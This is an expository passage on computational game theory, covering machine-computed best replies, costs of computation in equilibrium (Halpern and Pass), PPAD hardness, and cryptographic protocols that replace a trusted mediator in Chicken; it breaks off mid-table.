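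For every automaton, some automaton plays a best reply, but it may take a Turing machine to find that reply because no automaton can. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame asked whether this gap between playing and finding a best reply would disappear if all players were Turing machines, and proved that it would not. According to Dargaj and Simonsen, Nachbar and Zame's strategies also form equilibria without empty threats, so a player whose strategy creates this gap for his opponent isn't sacrificing his own payoff.

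Dargaj and Simonsen determined exactly which two-player games have this problem when players care about average payoffs. The answer depends on player 1's highest payoff in the table. If each of player 2's actions has a reply that earns player 1 this payoff, as in matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors, player 1 can predict player 2's action and choose that reply, so every computable strategy has a computable best reply. If some action of player 2 prevents player 1 from getting this payoff, as defection does in the prisoner's dilemma, then player 2 has a computable strategy whose best reply no program can play. A computer can check which case applies by scanning the table once.

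The condition is stricter if the two strategies must also be an equilibrium. Player 1 must have at least two actions, and the repeated game must have an equilibrium that gives him more than the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold him without randomizing. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition too. The condition stays the same if the equilibrium must also rule out empty threats. Dargaj and Simonsen leave open the exact conditions for discounted payoffs and for players who randomize.

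With discounting, these results apply only to exact best replies. If δ is 0.99, everything after round 600 is worth less than 0.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, so a program that contains the first 600 actions of a best reply loses almost nothing. The loss is large only when a player cares about the very distant future and faces an opponent designed to defeat programs.

### Programs with limited time, memory or length

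A more practical difficulty for most players is that finding a best reply takes too long, although one exists and a program could play it. Chen, Tang and Wang proved that this can happen even if the player has the full text of his opponent's program, that program runs in polynomial time and the game has a known length.

In one proof, the opponent has a logical formula with, say, 200 variables, each of which can be true or false. He treats the player's first 200 actions as values for these variables. If the values make the formula true, he cooperates from then on, and if not, he defects. To find out whether he can get the higher payoff, the player has to determine whether any of the 2²⁰⁰ possible choices makes the formula true, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. Unlike the player who faced the unknown 31-state automaton, this player has all the information he needs and lacks only the time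 to compute the answer.

Limits on memory lead to a similar result. An opponent with N bits of memory and a simple rule for updating them after each round is an automaton with up to 2^N states. When N is 100, the kind of graph that was convenient for tit for tat can have about 10³⁰ points. Chen, Tang and Wang proved that finding the best payoff against such an opponent is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe that some of these problems are harder than any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

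The best reply may also need a larger machine than the opponent's, when size includes both the bits of memory and the length of the updating program. If a plausible conjecture about memory is true, no fixed multiple of the opponent's size is always enough. This does not contradict the earlier result that an automaton of the opponent's size is enough, because that result counts only states.

When both players have limited time and both know it, the set of equilibria changes in two directions. In an infinitely repeated game, some equilibria exist for players who can use about n³ steps in round n but not for players who can use only about n². In these equilibria, one player asks questions that take more than n² steps to answer, and the other answers them to avoid punishment.

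Other equilibria exist only for the slower players. In the first round, one player offers the other a choice between an easy arrangement with a moderate payoff and a series of hard questions with a higher payoff for correct answers. A slow player takes the easy arrangement because he could not answer the questions. A faster player would choose the questions, so the equilibrium disappears if computers improve.

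Theorists have also limited the length of a program instead of its running time. Megiddo and Wigderson did this to obtain cooperation in games of known length, though their result depends on a further hypothesis. According to Chen, Tang and Wang, Gilles Lacôte showed in 2005 that players can sustain cooperation if and only if the shortest description of one player's strategy is much shorter than the number of rounds. This threshold resembles the one for automata when their memory is measured in bits. The limit is generous, since a program needs only about 20 extra bits to store the number of the last round in a game of a million rounds.

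### Discounting computation time

A fixed time limit is awkward because a player who needs 101 seconds gets nothing if the limit is 100. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) instead reduce a player's payoff gradually as he computes, multiplying it by a discount factor δ for every step his program takes rather than for every round of play. The players can have different discount factors. If two players both lose half their payoff after one second, but one's computer performs a million steps per second and the other's performs a trillion, the first loses roughly a millionth of his payoff per step and the second roughly a trillionth.

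One application is a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. In standard game theory Bob always wins, because nothing prevents him from naming the factors. In practice, Alice would probably win by sending a large enough number.

Fortnow and Santhanam proved that the outcome depends on how hard factoring is. If a randomized polynomial-time program can factor numbers on average, Bob always wins. If Alice can generate numbers that are hard to factor on average, in time proportional to their length, there are equilibria in which she gets a large payoff. The theorem also assumes that neither player's patience exceeds the other's by more than a fixed power, since Bob could factor Alice's numbers if his computer were fast enough.

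Their solution concept, uniform equilibrium, allows for computers becoming faster over time. Uniform equilibria exist even in some games that have no Nash equilibrium. In one such game, each player names a whole number and the larger number wins a pot of money. If time spent computing doesn't reduce the payoff, a player can always do better by naming a larger number. When payoffs are discounted for that time, both players spend so long writing down enormous numbers that the pot is worth almost nothing by the time they finish, and neither can gain much by changing strategy.

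Fortnow and Santhanam proved that every game with bounded, computable payoffs has a uniform equilibrium, even if the players have infinitely many actions. A game may have no equilibrium if computation is penalized in other ways. Fortnow and Santhanam's model covers only games in which each player moves once and payoffs are positive. If payoffs could be negative, a player who expected a loss would gain by computing for as long as possible, and might never move.

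### Finding an equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium differs from finding a best reply because no player's strategy is given in advance. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomize. His proof does not provide a fast way to find one.

Complexity theorists classify this task as a PPAD problem, which amounts to finding the end of a path in a huge network. The network has 2ⁿ points, each with at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out, and a short program computes the neighbours of any point. The searcher receives a point with an arrow leading out and none leading in. A path starts there, and it must end somewhere because the network is finite and paths cannot merge. The searcher has to find that end, or the start or end of another path. Following the arrows always works, but when n is 100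 it can take about 10³⁰ steps.

In 2006, theorists proved that finding a Nash equilibrium from a table of payoffs is as hard as any PPAD problem, even with only two players and a small error allowed. Finding an equilibrium with a particular property can be harder still. For example, it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which neither player's payoff is negative.

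Finding an equilibrium is easier when two patient players repeat the game. Michael Littman and Peter Stone showed in 2005 how to compute, in polynomial time, a pair of automata that form an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Their method relies mostly on the folk theorem, and a linear program can find the minimax values needed for the theorem's threats. With three or more players, finding an equilibrium of the repeated game is again PPAD-hard.

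PPAD problems might still turn out to be easy, so cryptographers have looked for evidence that they are hard. In 2015, Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen showed that they are hard if two cryptographic tools exist. The first is a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is a strong form of program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. They constructed a network with a path on which each point carries a digital signature. The scrambled program checks a point's signature and supplies the next one. A searcher cannot jump to the end of the path because that would require forging the last signature.

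Later work replaced obfuscation with more familiar assumptions. In 2021, Ruta Jawale, Yael Kalai, Dakshita Khurana and Rachel Zhang showed that PPAD is hard if solving certain systems of linear equations with small random errors takes nearly exponential time. As with codes, proving hardness without any such assumption would prove that P ≠ NP, because a computer can quickly check whether a proposed point is the end of a path.

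## Games in which computation itself has a price

Suppose someone receives a random odd number, n binary digits long, and has to say whether it is prime. He gets 2 for a right answer, loses 1,000 for a wrong one, and gets 1 if he declines to answer. In standard game theory he should always work out the answer, because the theory doesn't count the effort of computing. For a long number most people would decline, because that effort would outweigh the extra 1 for a right answer.

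This one-player game opens Halpern and Pass's general theory of costly computation, which they first drafted in 2007 and published in a journal in 2015. Their theory allows almost any charge, whether for time, memory, coin tosses, program length or changing strategy. Fortnow and Santhanam fixed one way of charging for time because they wanted a concrete model that would solve the factoring game.

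If the number is long enough, though, a player does better by answering "composite" without examining it than by declining. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and beyond about 2,900 binary digits fewer than one odd number in 1,002 is prime, so this answer earns more than 1 on average.

### What the players choose and what they pay for

Game theorists use Bayesian games to model players with private information, which they call a player's type. A Bayesian machine game has six parts:

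- a set of players
- a set of Turing machines, from which each player chooses one
- a set of possible types, with one type for each player and one for "nature", which covers facts that no player observes
- the probability of each combination of types, which all the players know
- a complexity function for each player, which assigns a whole number to each machine on each input, including the coin tosses it uses
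- a utility function for each player, which determines his payoff from everyone's types, actions and complexities

Each player chooses his machine before he learns his type. The machine then reads the type, tosses coins if necessary, and produces an action. Nash equilibrium is defined as usual, with machines as the strategies and each player's payoff averaged over types and coin tosses. Rubinstein's penalty for states is the special case in which complexity is the number of states, whatever the input. Because a player's utility can also depend on other players' complexity, the model covers a player who only wants to finish computing before his rival.

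With these changes, a basic property of Bayesian games can fail. Normally, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each type, because otherwise the player could change his action for that type alone. In the primality game with numbers of about 100 binary digits, suppose that any test for primality lowers the player's payoff by 2, while a machine that always gives the same answer lowers it by nothing. The best machine always declines. If the number is prime, a machine that always answers "prime" would have done better, but the player can't give that answer only for primes without running the test and losing 2.

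A player can also strictly prefer to randomize when computation lowers his payoff. In standard theory, a player who randomizes in equilibrium is indifferent among the actions he might take, and critics have long complained that he then has no positive reason to randomize. But the fastest practical tests for primality use random numbers. In a game that involves testing for primality, if only those tests are fast enough to avoid the loss of payoff, a machine that randomizes does strictly better than any that does not.

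### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser loses 1, and a draw is worth 0. In the ordinary game's only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass charge a player 1 if his machine always plays the same action and 2 if it randomizes, and the game then has no equilibrium. Whatever the opponent does, some single action does at least as well as any mixture and has a charge 1 lower, so neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But if neither randomizes, at least one of them is not winning, and he could win by switching to the action that beats his opponent's.

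Free coin tosses do not solve the problem if long computations still cost something. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free. A machine that tosses a coin T times has 2^T equally likely results, and it cannot divide them into three equal groups because 2^T is not a multiple of 3, but it can come very close. The player tosses twice and plays rock after two heads, paper after heads and tails, and scissors after tails and heads. After two tails he starts again, and if all 10,000 tosses are tails, he plays rock. His opponent can then gain at most 1/2^10,000 per game, so the players are in equilibrium if they ignore tiny gains.

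Halpern and Pass think people could be bad at randomizing because it has a cost. They note that champions in rock-paper-scissors tournaments cannot be choosing uniformly, since a player who does so wins and loses equally often on average against any opponent. But champions have a reason to avoid uniform choice even without that cost, because other strategies let them exploit their opponents' habits. Also, when a game has no equilibrium, equilibrium analysis doesn't predict what players will do instead.

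If randomization is free, an equilibrium must exist in any game with finitely many types and a finite list of machines that do not toss coins, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities and payoffs to any accuracy. A player may pick a machine from the list at random, and his payoff includes only the cost of the machine he draws. Each machine then works like an action in an ordinary finite game, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium.

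The harder part of the proof is to show that a Turing machine can make the random choice, since in some games every equilibrium has irrational probabilities. The equilibrium conditions are polynomial inequalities. A theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski implies that if they have any solution, they have one in numbers that a program can calculate to any accuracy. The machine divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are these probabilities. It then generates a random number one binary digit at a time until the digits determine which segment the number is in. It stops with probability 1, but no fixed time limit is always long enough, so the theorem fails if such long runs reduce a player's payoff at all. One defence of treating randomization as free is Aumann's view that players do not actually toss coins, and that the probabilities describe what others believe about them.

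The revelation principle fails too. The principle is that whatever players can achieve in equilibrium with a mediator's help, they can also achieve by truthfully telling some mediator everything they know and following his advice. Suppose two players each hold a string of 1,000 bits, and the strings are either identical or agree in at most 9 places. Each player gets 1 if he correctly guesses which is the case and has sent no more than 10 bits, and otherwise gets 0. A mediator can tell them the answer by comparing the first 10 bits of each string, but a player who reports his whole string gets 0 whoever the mediator is, because he has sent more than 10 bits.

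Even empty threats become harder to define in these games, because a simple rule that is sometimes wrong may still be worth keeping. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) addresses this problem.

### Tit for tat when counting rounds costs something

Halpern and Pass get cooperation from plain tit for tat in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. In their version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each −3, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets −5. The game lasts N rounds, and payoffs in round m are multiplied by δ^m. In each round, a machine receives the opponent's last action as input, so tit for tat only has to copy it and needs no memory. A machine that uses memory reduces its player's payoff by at least α.

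Halpern and Pass prove that two tit-for-tat machines are an equilibrium if α is at least 2δ^N, δ is above 0.5 and N is above 2:

1. A player facing tit for tat can gain 2 by defecting in the last round, which is worth 2δ^N.
2. If he first defects in an earlier round k, he gains 2δ^k at once but gets at least 6 less in the next round. He loses at least 6δ^(k+1) − 2δ^k overall. So only a defection in the last round alone is profitable.
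3. To defect in that round alone, he has to keep count of the rounds. This takes memory, which costs at least as much as he gains.
4. A machine without memory can only leave the timing to chance, for instance by defecting with a small probability whenever it sees cooperation. It is then at least as likely to defect for the first time before round N as in round N. If the probability of a first defection in round N is p, the average gain is at most p(2δ^N − (6δ^N − 2δ^(N−1))), or pδ^(N−1)(2 − 4δ). This is negative when δ is above 0.5.

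Step 4 would fail with the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 used elsewhere, because the bound would be pδ^(N−1)(1 − δ), which is positive.

With discounting, any charge for memory, however small, is enough to deter defection in the last round if the game is long enough. If δ is 0.95, memory must cost about 1.2 in a game of 10 rounds but only 0.012 in a game of 100 rounds, in which steady cooperation is worth about 57. Without discounting, the last defection is worth 2 however long the game is, so a small charge must grow with the number of rounds to deter it. A charge for each bit of a counter grows very slowly. At 0.1 per bit, the game would have to last more than half a million rounds before the charge was large enough.

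Rubinstein's charge for states had the opposite effect, because his automata need a second state to respond to a defection. Here players see the opponent's last action without charge, so tit for tat incurs no larger charge than unconditional cooperation. Halpern and Pass can add charges for other kinds of computation, but only if they exempt machines as simple as tit for tat. If players were charged even slightly for looking at the opponent's last move, as they are in effect in Banks and Sundaram's model, each would stop looking and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

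### Random enough for tennis

A tennis player serves to the receiver's left or right and gains by being unpredictable, but professionals switch direction too often. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analysed nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches. The average correlation between successive first serves was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women, where independent choices would give 0. By their estimates, a typical man who has just served to the right does so again 42 per cent of the time, and a typical woman 34 per cent. Higher-ranked men were less predictable, but rank made no clear difference among women.

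Halpern and Pass suggest that randomizing well and spotting a pattern in the other player's serves both take concentration. The server then only needs to be random enough to fool a receiver who makes a limited effort. They make this precise with a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that expands a short random string of bits, the seed, into a longer string that looks random to anyone with limited computing power. A generator is (T, ε)-pseudorandom if no machine whose size and running time are at most T can predict the next bit from the earlier bits with probability above 1/2 + ε. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed until one produced the observed bits. Efficient generators exist if, for example, it is hard to factor products of large primes.

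In their simplified game there are ℓ serves. Before each serve the receiver may guess the side, and he wins a point from the server if he is right and loses one if he is wrong. The server incurs a prohibitive penalty if he tosses more than ℓ₀ coins, where ℓ₀ is far smaller than ℓ. The receiver incurs no penalty if he never guesses, a small one if he guesses with a machine within the limit T, and a prohibitive one if his machine exceeds T.

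In equilibrium the server tosses ℓ₀ coins, expands them with the generator and serves accordingly, and the receiver never guesses. Guessing would gain the receiver at most 2ε per serve on average, or 0.02 over 10,000 serves if ε is one in a million. A charge of 2εℓ is therefore enough to deter him. Halpern and Pass set the charge at εℓ + 1, which is enough if εℓ is at most 1.

Real serves are much easier to predict than this. A receiver who expected a man to serve to the left after every serve to the right would be correct about 58 per cent of the time, and would need to remember only the previous serve. In the simplified game such guesses are worth about 0.16 each, so the effort of making a guess would have to reduce the receiver's payoff by at least that much.

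Muscle memory is a rival explanation for correlated serves. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, show that it can produce them even in equilibrium, because a serve may be more or less effective when it repeats the last one. They still find that most of the elite players they studied could win more often by serving differently. They trace the mistakes mainly to wrong beliefs about both players' strengths and weaknesses, and much less to failing to work out the best serve given those beliefs. This counts against an explanation based on computation costs, unless forming accurate beliefs is itself the costly part.

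### Decisions by one person

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, apply the same framework to people deciding alone and use it to explain the weight people give to first impressions. Suppose someone has to guess a hidden bit and gets 1 if he is right. He can read a series of signals, each correct three times in four, but each one he reads takes 0.03 off his payoff. If he settles the number in advance, he should read three, which make him right 84 per cent of the time. Two more would raise this by only about 5 percentage points, but reading them would take another 0.06 off his payoff. He therefore ignores everything after the third signal, even if all the later ones contradict his guess.

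In this framework, information can also have value when standard decision theory treats it as worthless. For example, a safe might contain a valuable secret and have a 40-digit binary combination. An owner who learns the first 20 digits learns nothing about the secret, but has only about a million combinations to try instead of about a trillion.

### Whether such costs explain anything

A theorist can make any strategies that programs can play into an equilibrium by assigning a high enough cost to every other machine. Halpern and Pass raise this objection themselves and reply that switching costs are real, because people keep to strategies they know are not the best when changing them is too much trouble. That is true, but it does not show how large the costs are in any particular case, and if their size is unknown, the theory can fit any behaviour.

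Their proposed experiment is a better answer. If people cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because counting rounds is costly, they should behave differently when a counter shows how many rounds are left. A change in behaviour would not prove this explanation, since a counter also draws attention to the approaching end. But if the counter made no difference, the cost of counting could hardly explain their cooperation.

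A harder objection to answer, which also applies to Rubinstein's model, is that finding the best machine costs players nothing. Halpern and Pass also assume that every player knows each machine's cost on each input, though *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) concedes that in practice nobody knows how long a machine will take. A theorist can represent this uncertainty by letting the costs depend on nature's type. The player then needs to work out the probability that, say, a machine will stop within 10,000 steps, which also takes computation.

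Charging players for choosing a machine leads to a regress. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out that deciding how much to think is another optimization problem, typically harder than the original. The game theorist Reinhard Selten raised the same difficulty in 2001. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) puts his argument in terms of time: if each level of deciding how to decide takes at least some minimum time, infinitely many levels take an infinite amount of time.

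Halpern and Pass reply that their model is meant for players with enough experience to know how the machines behave. For other cases they sketch a player who starts with a few machines he understands. He can think, which may give him more machines or better estimates, and he can stop and act at any point. The regress is a serious problem if an equilibrium is supposed to describe someone facing a task for the first time. It matters less for a routine kept through years of practice, such as a professional's serve.

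### Selfish players and secure protocols

In cryptography, Halpern and Pass prove a theorem about a whole class of games, which avoids the objection that they chose convenient costs. The theorem concerns protocols (rules for exchanging messages) that replace a trusted mediator who collects everyone's private inputs and returns the results of a calculation.

Cryptographers require that malicious players can influence the results of such a protocol only by choosing their own inputs, and that they learn nothing they could not efficiently compute from the results they receive. To prove this, cryptographers show that for every attack on the protocol there is a simulator, a machine that deals only with the mediator and produces results nobody can tell apart from those of the attack. This definition does not cover whether anyone wants to follow the protocol. Game theorists address that by requiring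 that if honest use of the mediator is an equilibrium, following the protocol is one too, with the same outcomes, but they traditionally ignore the cost of computation.

In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Halpern and Pass extend the game theorists' requirement to games with computation costs. A protocol universally implements a mediator if it preserves the equilibrium in every game of a large class. This definition already covers privacy. If the protocol leaked one player's input to another, the second player would profit from the leak in some game in the class. The first player would then refuse to follow the protocol in that game, even though he would trust the mediator.

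This argument depends on computation being costly. Suppose the mediator announces the product of two large primes and the protocol also reveals the primes. A player with free computation could have factored the product anyway, so the protocol gives that player no new information.

The main theorem shows that a slightly stronger form of universal implementation is equivalent to a variant of precise secure computation, which Silvio Micali and Pass introduced in 2006. The usual definition of security compares only the worst-case running times of the attacker and the simulator, while the precise version requires the simulator to be about as fast as the attacker in each run. If an attack took a second in most runs and a day in a few, a simulator that always took a day would satisfy the usual definition, but a player whose utility depends on running time would not consider the attack and the simulation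 equivalent.

Both directions of the proof are by contradiction. If a player could profit by deviating from a secure protocol, the simulator for his deviation would give him nearly the same profit with the mediator, at nearly the same computational cost, so honesty towards the mediator would not be an equilibrium. Conversely, if no simulator can match some attack, there must be a test that distinguishes the attack from its simulations. Halpern and Pass turn this test into the payoffs of a game in which doing nothing is best with the mediator but the attack is better under the protocol.

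The theorem assumes that players never prefer to compute more and that following the protocol costs no more than using the mediator. The second assumption is reasonable only if costs are coarse, so that a large number of steps counts as one unit. The equilibrium with the mediator must also remain an equilibrium if computers become moderately faster. The variant is weaker than the standard definition in one respect, because the simulator may be tailored to the particular test it has to pass.

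The equivalence implies that a protocol that guards against selfish players in essentially every game must be as secure as one that guards against malicious players. A protocol that only has to work in some games can be simpler. Suppose an honest player is sure of a payoff of 1/2, while a cheater gets at most 1 if undetected and 0 if caught. A protocol that catches cheaters half the time is then good enough, because cheating yields at most 1/2 on average.

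Requiring computation can also discourage players from lying. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who want to learn a result but prefer that the others don't. Suppose two such players each hold a bit and want to know whether both bits are 1. A player who holds 0 already knows the answer, so he can mislead the other by reporting 1 without losing anything, even if the mediator is honest. Halpern and Pass suggest making anyone who reports 1 solve a computational puzzle. The puzzle should take more effort than misleading the other player is worth, but little enough that a player who really holds 1 would still solve it to learn the answer.

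## Cryptographic conversation in place of a trusted mediator

A mediator can help even players who have no private information to report, because he can privately advise each of them what to do. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which C stands for chickening out and D for daring.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player would like to dare (D) while the other chickens out (C), but if both dare, both get 0. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and the other chickens out, for payoffs of 5 and 1. In the third, each player tosses a separate coin to choose between C and D. They average 5/2 each, because they both dare a quarter of the time. If they both watch a single coin toss and use it to choose who dares, they average 3 each.

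### What a mediator adds

Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that a mediator can do better than the public coin. The mediator draws one of the outcomes (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C), each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player only their own move. If both obey, each averages (4 + 1 + 5)/3 = 10/3. The players are free to disobey, so the plan is a correlated equilibrium only if neither can gain by disobeying while the other obeys.

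- A player who hears D knows that the other heard C. Daring gives him 5, the highest payoff in the table.
- A player who hears C knows that the other is equally likely to have heard C or D. Obeying gives him (4 + 1)/2 = 5/2 on average, and daring gives him (5 + 0)/2 = 5/2, so he gains nothing by disobeying.

No mediator can give both players more than 10/3, because a player told C is already indifferent between obeying and daring. If the mediator drew (C, C) more often, that player would dare. The advice must be private for the same reason. A player told C who could guess the other's advice even slightly better than a coin toss would profit by daring whenever he expected the other to chicken out.

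Mediators do not always help. If this one drew (D, D) instead of (C, C), obeying it would still be optimal, but each player would average only 2.

### Why two players cannot simply talk

Players without a mediator may still be able to talk before they move. Economists call this cheap talk because the messages themselves do not affect anyone's payoff. Imre Bárány showed that two players with unlimited computing power cannot reach 10/3 each in this way. When the conversation ends, both have the same record of it. Each may also have private information, such as his own coin tosses, but given the record, this reveals nothing about the other player's private information. Their moves are therefore independent given the record, and in equilibrium they must form a Nash equilibrium of Chicken. The conversation can only select one of the three equilibria. The two players' payoffs in these equilibria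 add up to 6, 6 and 5, so the players cannot both average more than 3.

Encrypted messages do not change this, because they are part of the record and a player with unlimited computing power can read them.

Larger groups can keep secrets without codes. Someone can add a random number to a secret, then give the total to one helper and the random number to another. Neither helper alone learns anything about the secret, however fast his computer, but together they can recover it. Bárány showed that four people can do without a mediator, even in a game that only two of them play, because the other two help to hide information from the players. *Cryptography and Game Theory* (Dodis and Rabin, 2007) surveys the general results. Four participants with private lines between them can protect a calculation against one cheat. Three can do it with a small probability of error if they can also make public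 announcements. Elchanan Ben-Porath also replaced mediators without limiting anyone's computing power. In 1998 he proposed that the others punish a cheat by playing the Nash equilibrium that is worst for him.

### Encrypting a move

Two players without a mediator need codes that neither can break. With public-key encryption, Alice publishes one key for encrypting messages to her and keeps secret a related key for decrypting them. In Chicken, the only possible messages are C and D. If each had a single encrypted form, Bob could encrypt both letters himself and see which one matched the encrypted message. Every encryption therefore includes a fresh random number, which gives each message an enormous number of possible encrypted forms.

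A toy version of the ElGamal system shows how this works. All numbers are remainders after division by 23. Alice's private key is 5 and her public key is 2⁵, which leaves 9. Let the number 3 stand for C. To encrypt it, Bob picks a random exponent, say 4, and sends the pair 2⁴ = 16 and 3 × 9⁴ = 18. Alice raises 16 to the power of her private key, which gives 6, and divides 18 by 6 to get 3. An eavesdropper would have to find which power of 2 leaves 9. That is easy here, but nobody knows a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer with a suitable prime hundreds of digits long in place of 23.

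Anyone can also disguise an encrypted message without reading it. If Bob multiplies the two numbers by 2³ and 9³, he gets 13 and 12, which still decrypt to 3. Even Alice cannot tell which of several encryptions of C he started from.

### The protocol step by step

*A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) replaces the mediator with encryption of this kind. Its first version is for players who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should. Alice and Bob start from a list of the three outcomes, each pairing a move for her with a move for him.

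1. Alice shuffles the list, encrypts all six moves separately with her own public key, and sends Bob the three encrypted pairs.
2. Bob picks a pair at random. He disguises Alice's move so that she cannot tell which pair it came from, masks his own move with a random number, and sends both back.
3. Alice decrypts the first message and learns her move. The second gives her Bob's move combined with the mask, which looks random to her, and she sends it to him.
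4. Bob removes the mask and learns his move.

Suppose Alice's shuffled list is (D, C), (C, C), (C, D) and Bob picks the second pair. Alice reads C. She knows the order of the list but not whether Bob picked the second pair or the third, so she thinks he is equally likely to have C or D. Bob also reads C. He knows which position he picked but not which pair Alice put there, so it could be (D, C) or (C, C). Each therefore knows only what the mediator would have told them.

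Players who break the rules could do much better. Alice could send three copies of (D, C) and always get 5. Bob could discard Alice's encrypted move, send her an encryption of C that he made himself, and then dare. To prevent this, the full protocol requires zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without telling him anything else. A common way to prove that a list is a genuine shuffle works like this:

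- Alice makes a second encrypted list by shuffling and disguising the first one again.
- Bob tosses a coin. Depending on the result, he asks her either to open the second list and show that it contains the right three pairs, or to show how she made it from the first.
- They repeat this with a new second list each time.

If the first list is false, Alice can answer at most one of the two questions, so Bob catches her at least half the time. Her chance of going undetected through 40 repetitions is less than one in a trillion. Bob learns nothing about the order of the first list, because he never gets both answers about the same second list, and he could have produced either answer himself. He also proves that the message he returned is a disguised entry from Alice's list, without revealing which one.

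Dodis and colleagues also shortened the third step. Alice sends Bob his column of the shuffled list, with the random numbers she used to encrypt it, and he checks the entry he picked by encrypting it again. He learns nothing about Alice's move from the column, since he already knew that it contained two Cs and a D. The whole conversation takes five messages and requires about one and a half times the number of outcomes multiplied by the security parameter in disguising operations. For Chicken, with three outcomes and a parameter of 100, that is 450.

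### A player who stops midway

Cryptography can expose a cheat but cannot force a player to make a particular move. Alice also learns her move before Bob learns his, and if it is C she expects only 5/2, so she may prefer to break off the conversation. Dodis and Rabin point out that Bob would not deter her by then playing C with probability 2/3, his average under the mediator, because she could dare and average 10/3. If she stopped whenever she read C, she would average about 3.9 over the whole game.

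Dodis and colleagues instead have Bob hold her to her minimax value. In Chicken he does this by daring, which leaves her with at most 1, so she does better to finish the conversation, which is worth 5/2 to her. The same punishment works in every two-player game. Advice in a correlated equilibrium is always a best reply to what the other player might be doing, and a best reply never yields less than the minimax value. A player therefore cannot gain by stopping, whatever advice he has received.

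In a computational Nash equilibrium, both players use polynomial-time strategies, and neither can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another polynomial-time strategy. By the theorem, if secure two-party protocols exist, then for every correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, the game with conversation added has a computational Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs. As in Halpern and Pass's equivalence theorem, if a player could cheat and earn noticeably more on average than he could with a mediator, his cheating would provide a way to tell the protocol from the mediator, which would contradict the protocol's security.

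To punish a cheater, the other players must know what would lower his payoff. Dodis and Rabin note that the punishment does not extend directly to players with private information about their own payoffs, or to groups in which punishing one player may benefit his accomplice.

### The codes that the players need

Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013) proved in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that the players cannot avoid relying on strong cryptography. In their version of Chicken, the players get 15 each if both chicken out, 0 each if both dare, and 21 for the one who dares and 6 for the other if only one does. A mediator can give each player an average of 14. Any conversation that achieves this in a computational Nash equilibrium can be turned into a protocol for oblivious transfer, a basic tool of cryptography. In one form of oblivious transfer, a sender transmits a bit that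 arrives half the time, and the sender does not learn whether it arrived. The mediator's advice creates a similar uncertainty, because a player advised to dare knows the other's move, while a player advised to chicken out knows neither the other's move nor whether the other knows his.

Tossing a fair coin by conversation requires only a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Alice commits to a bit, Bob announces his, and Alice then reveals hers. The coin counts as heads if the bits match. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, compare Alice's commitment to a sealed envelope, since Bob cannot read the bit early and Alice cannot change it. If she refuses to reveal her bit, Bob can treat her as having lost the toss. Hubáček and colleagues showed that in some games the players need a one-way function.

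### The parallel work of Urbano and Vila

The economists Vila and Urbano had been working on the same problem for several years. Their *Pre-play communication and coordination in two-player games* (1997) describes a conversation in which neither player wants to deviate and each can detect when the other breaks the rules. They aimed to settle the two-player case that Bárány and Françoise Forges had left open. The published version, *Computational Complexity and Communication* (2002), covers every correlated equilibrium of a two-player game whose payoffs are rational numbers. They designed the conversation so that profitable deviations would be too complicated to compute.

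In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Halpern and Pass credit Urbano and Vila with the idea of modelling players as polynomial-time machines, and Dodis, Halevi and Rabin with formalizing it. Dodis and Rabin also think the two works differ mainly in how they define equilibrium, since Urbano and Vila did not explicitly adapt their definition to players who might break a code by luck.

More seriously, Hubáček and colleagues report that *Problems With Coordination in Two-Player Games*, Teague's 2008 comment on the 2002 article, showed that Urbano and Vila's approach is flawed. The protocol of Dodis and colleagues is therefore a more reliable basis for the two-player result.

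In *Computationally restricted unmediated talk under incomplete information*, Urbano and Vila (2004) turn to players with private information. They consider a mediator who first collects reports from the players and then advises them, and they present a two-phase conversation meant to achieve any equilibrium payoff such a mediator makes possible.

### Games in which the threat is empty

In Chicken, Bob's threat to dare is credible because he gets 5 if Alice gives way. In other games, holding a cheat to his minimax value may hurt the punisher too, so the threat may not be credible. Ben-Porath's alternative is to punish the cheat with the Nash equilibrium that is worst for him. That threat is credible because nobody gains by deviating alone from a Nash equilibrium. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) uses this punishment in a protocol for choosing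 at random among a game's Nash equilibria. But a mediator's main attraction is that he can offer more than any such mixture.

Hubáček and colleagues proved that players cannot achieve some of these better payoffs. The following game is modeled on their proof. Alice chooses the row and Bob chooses the column.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
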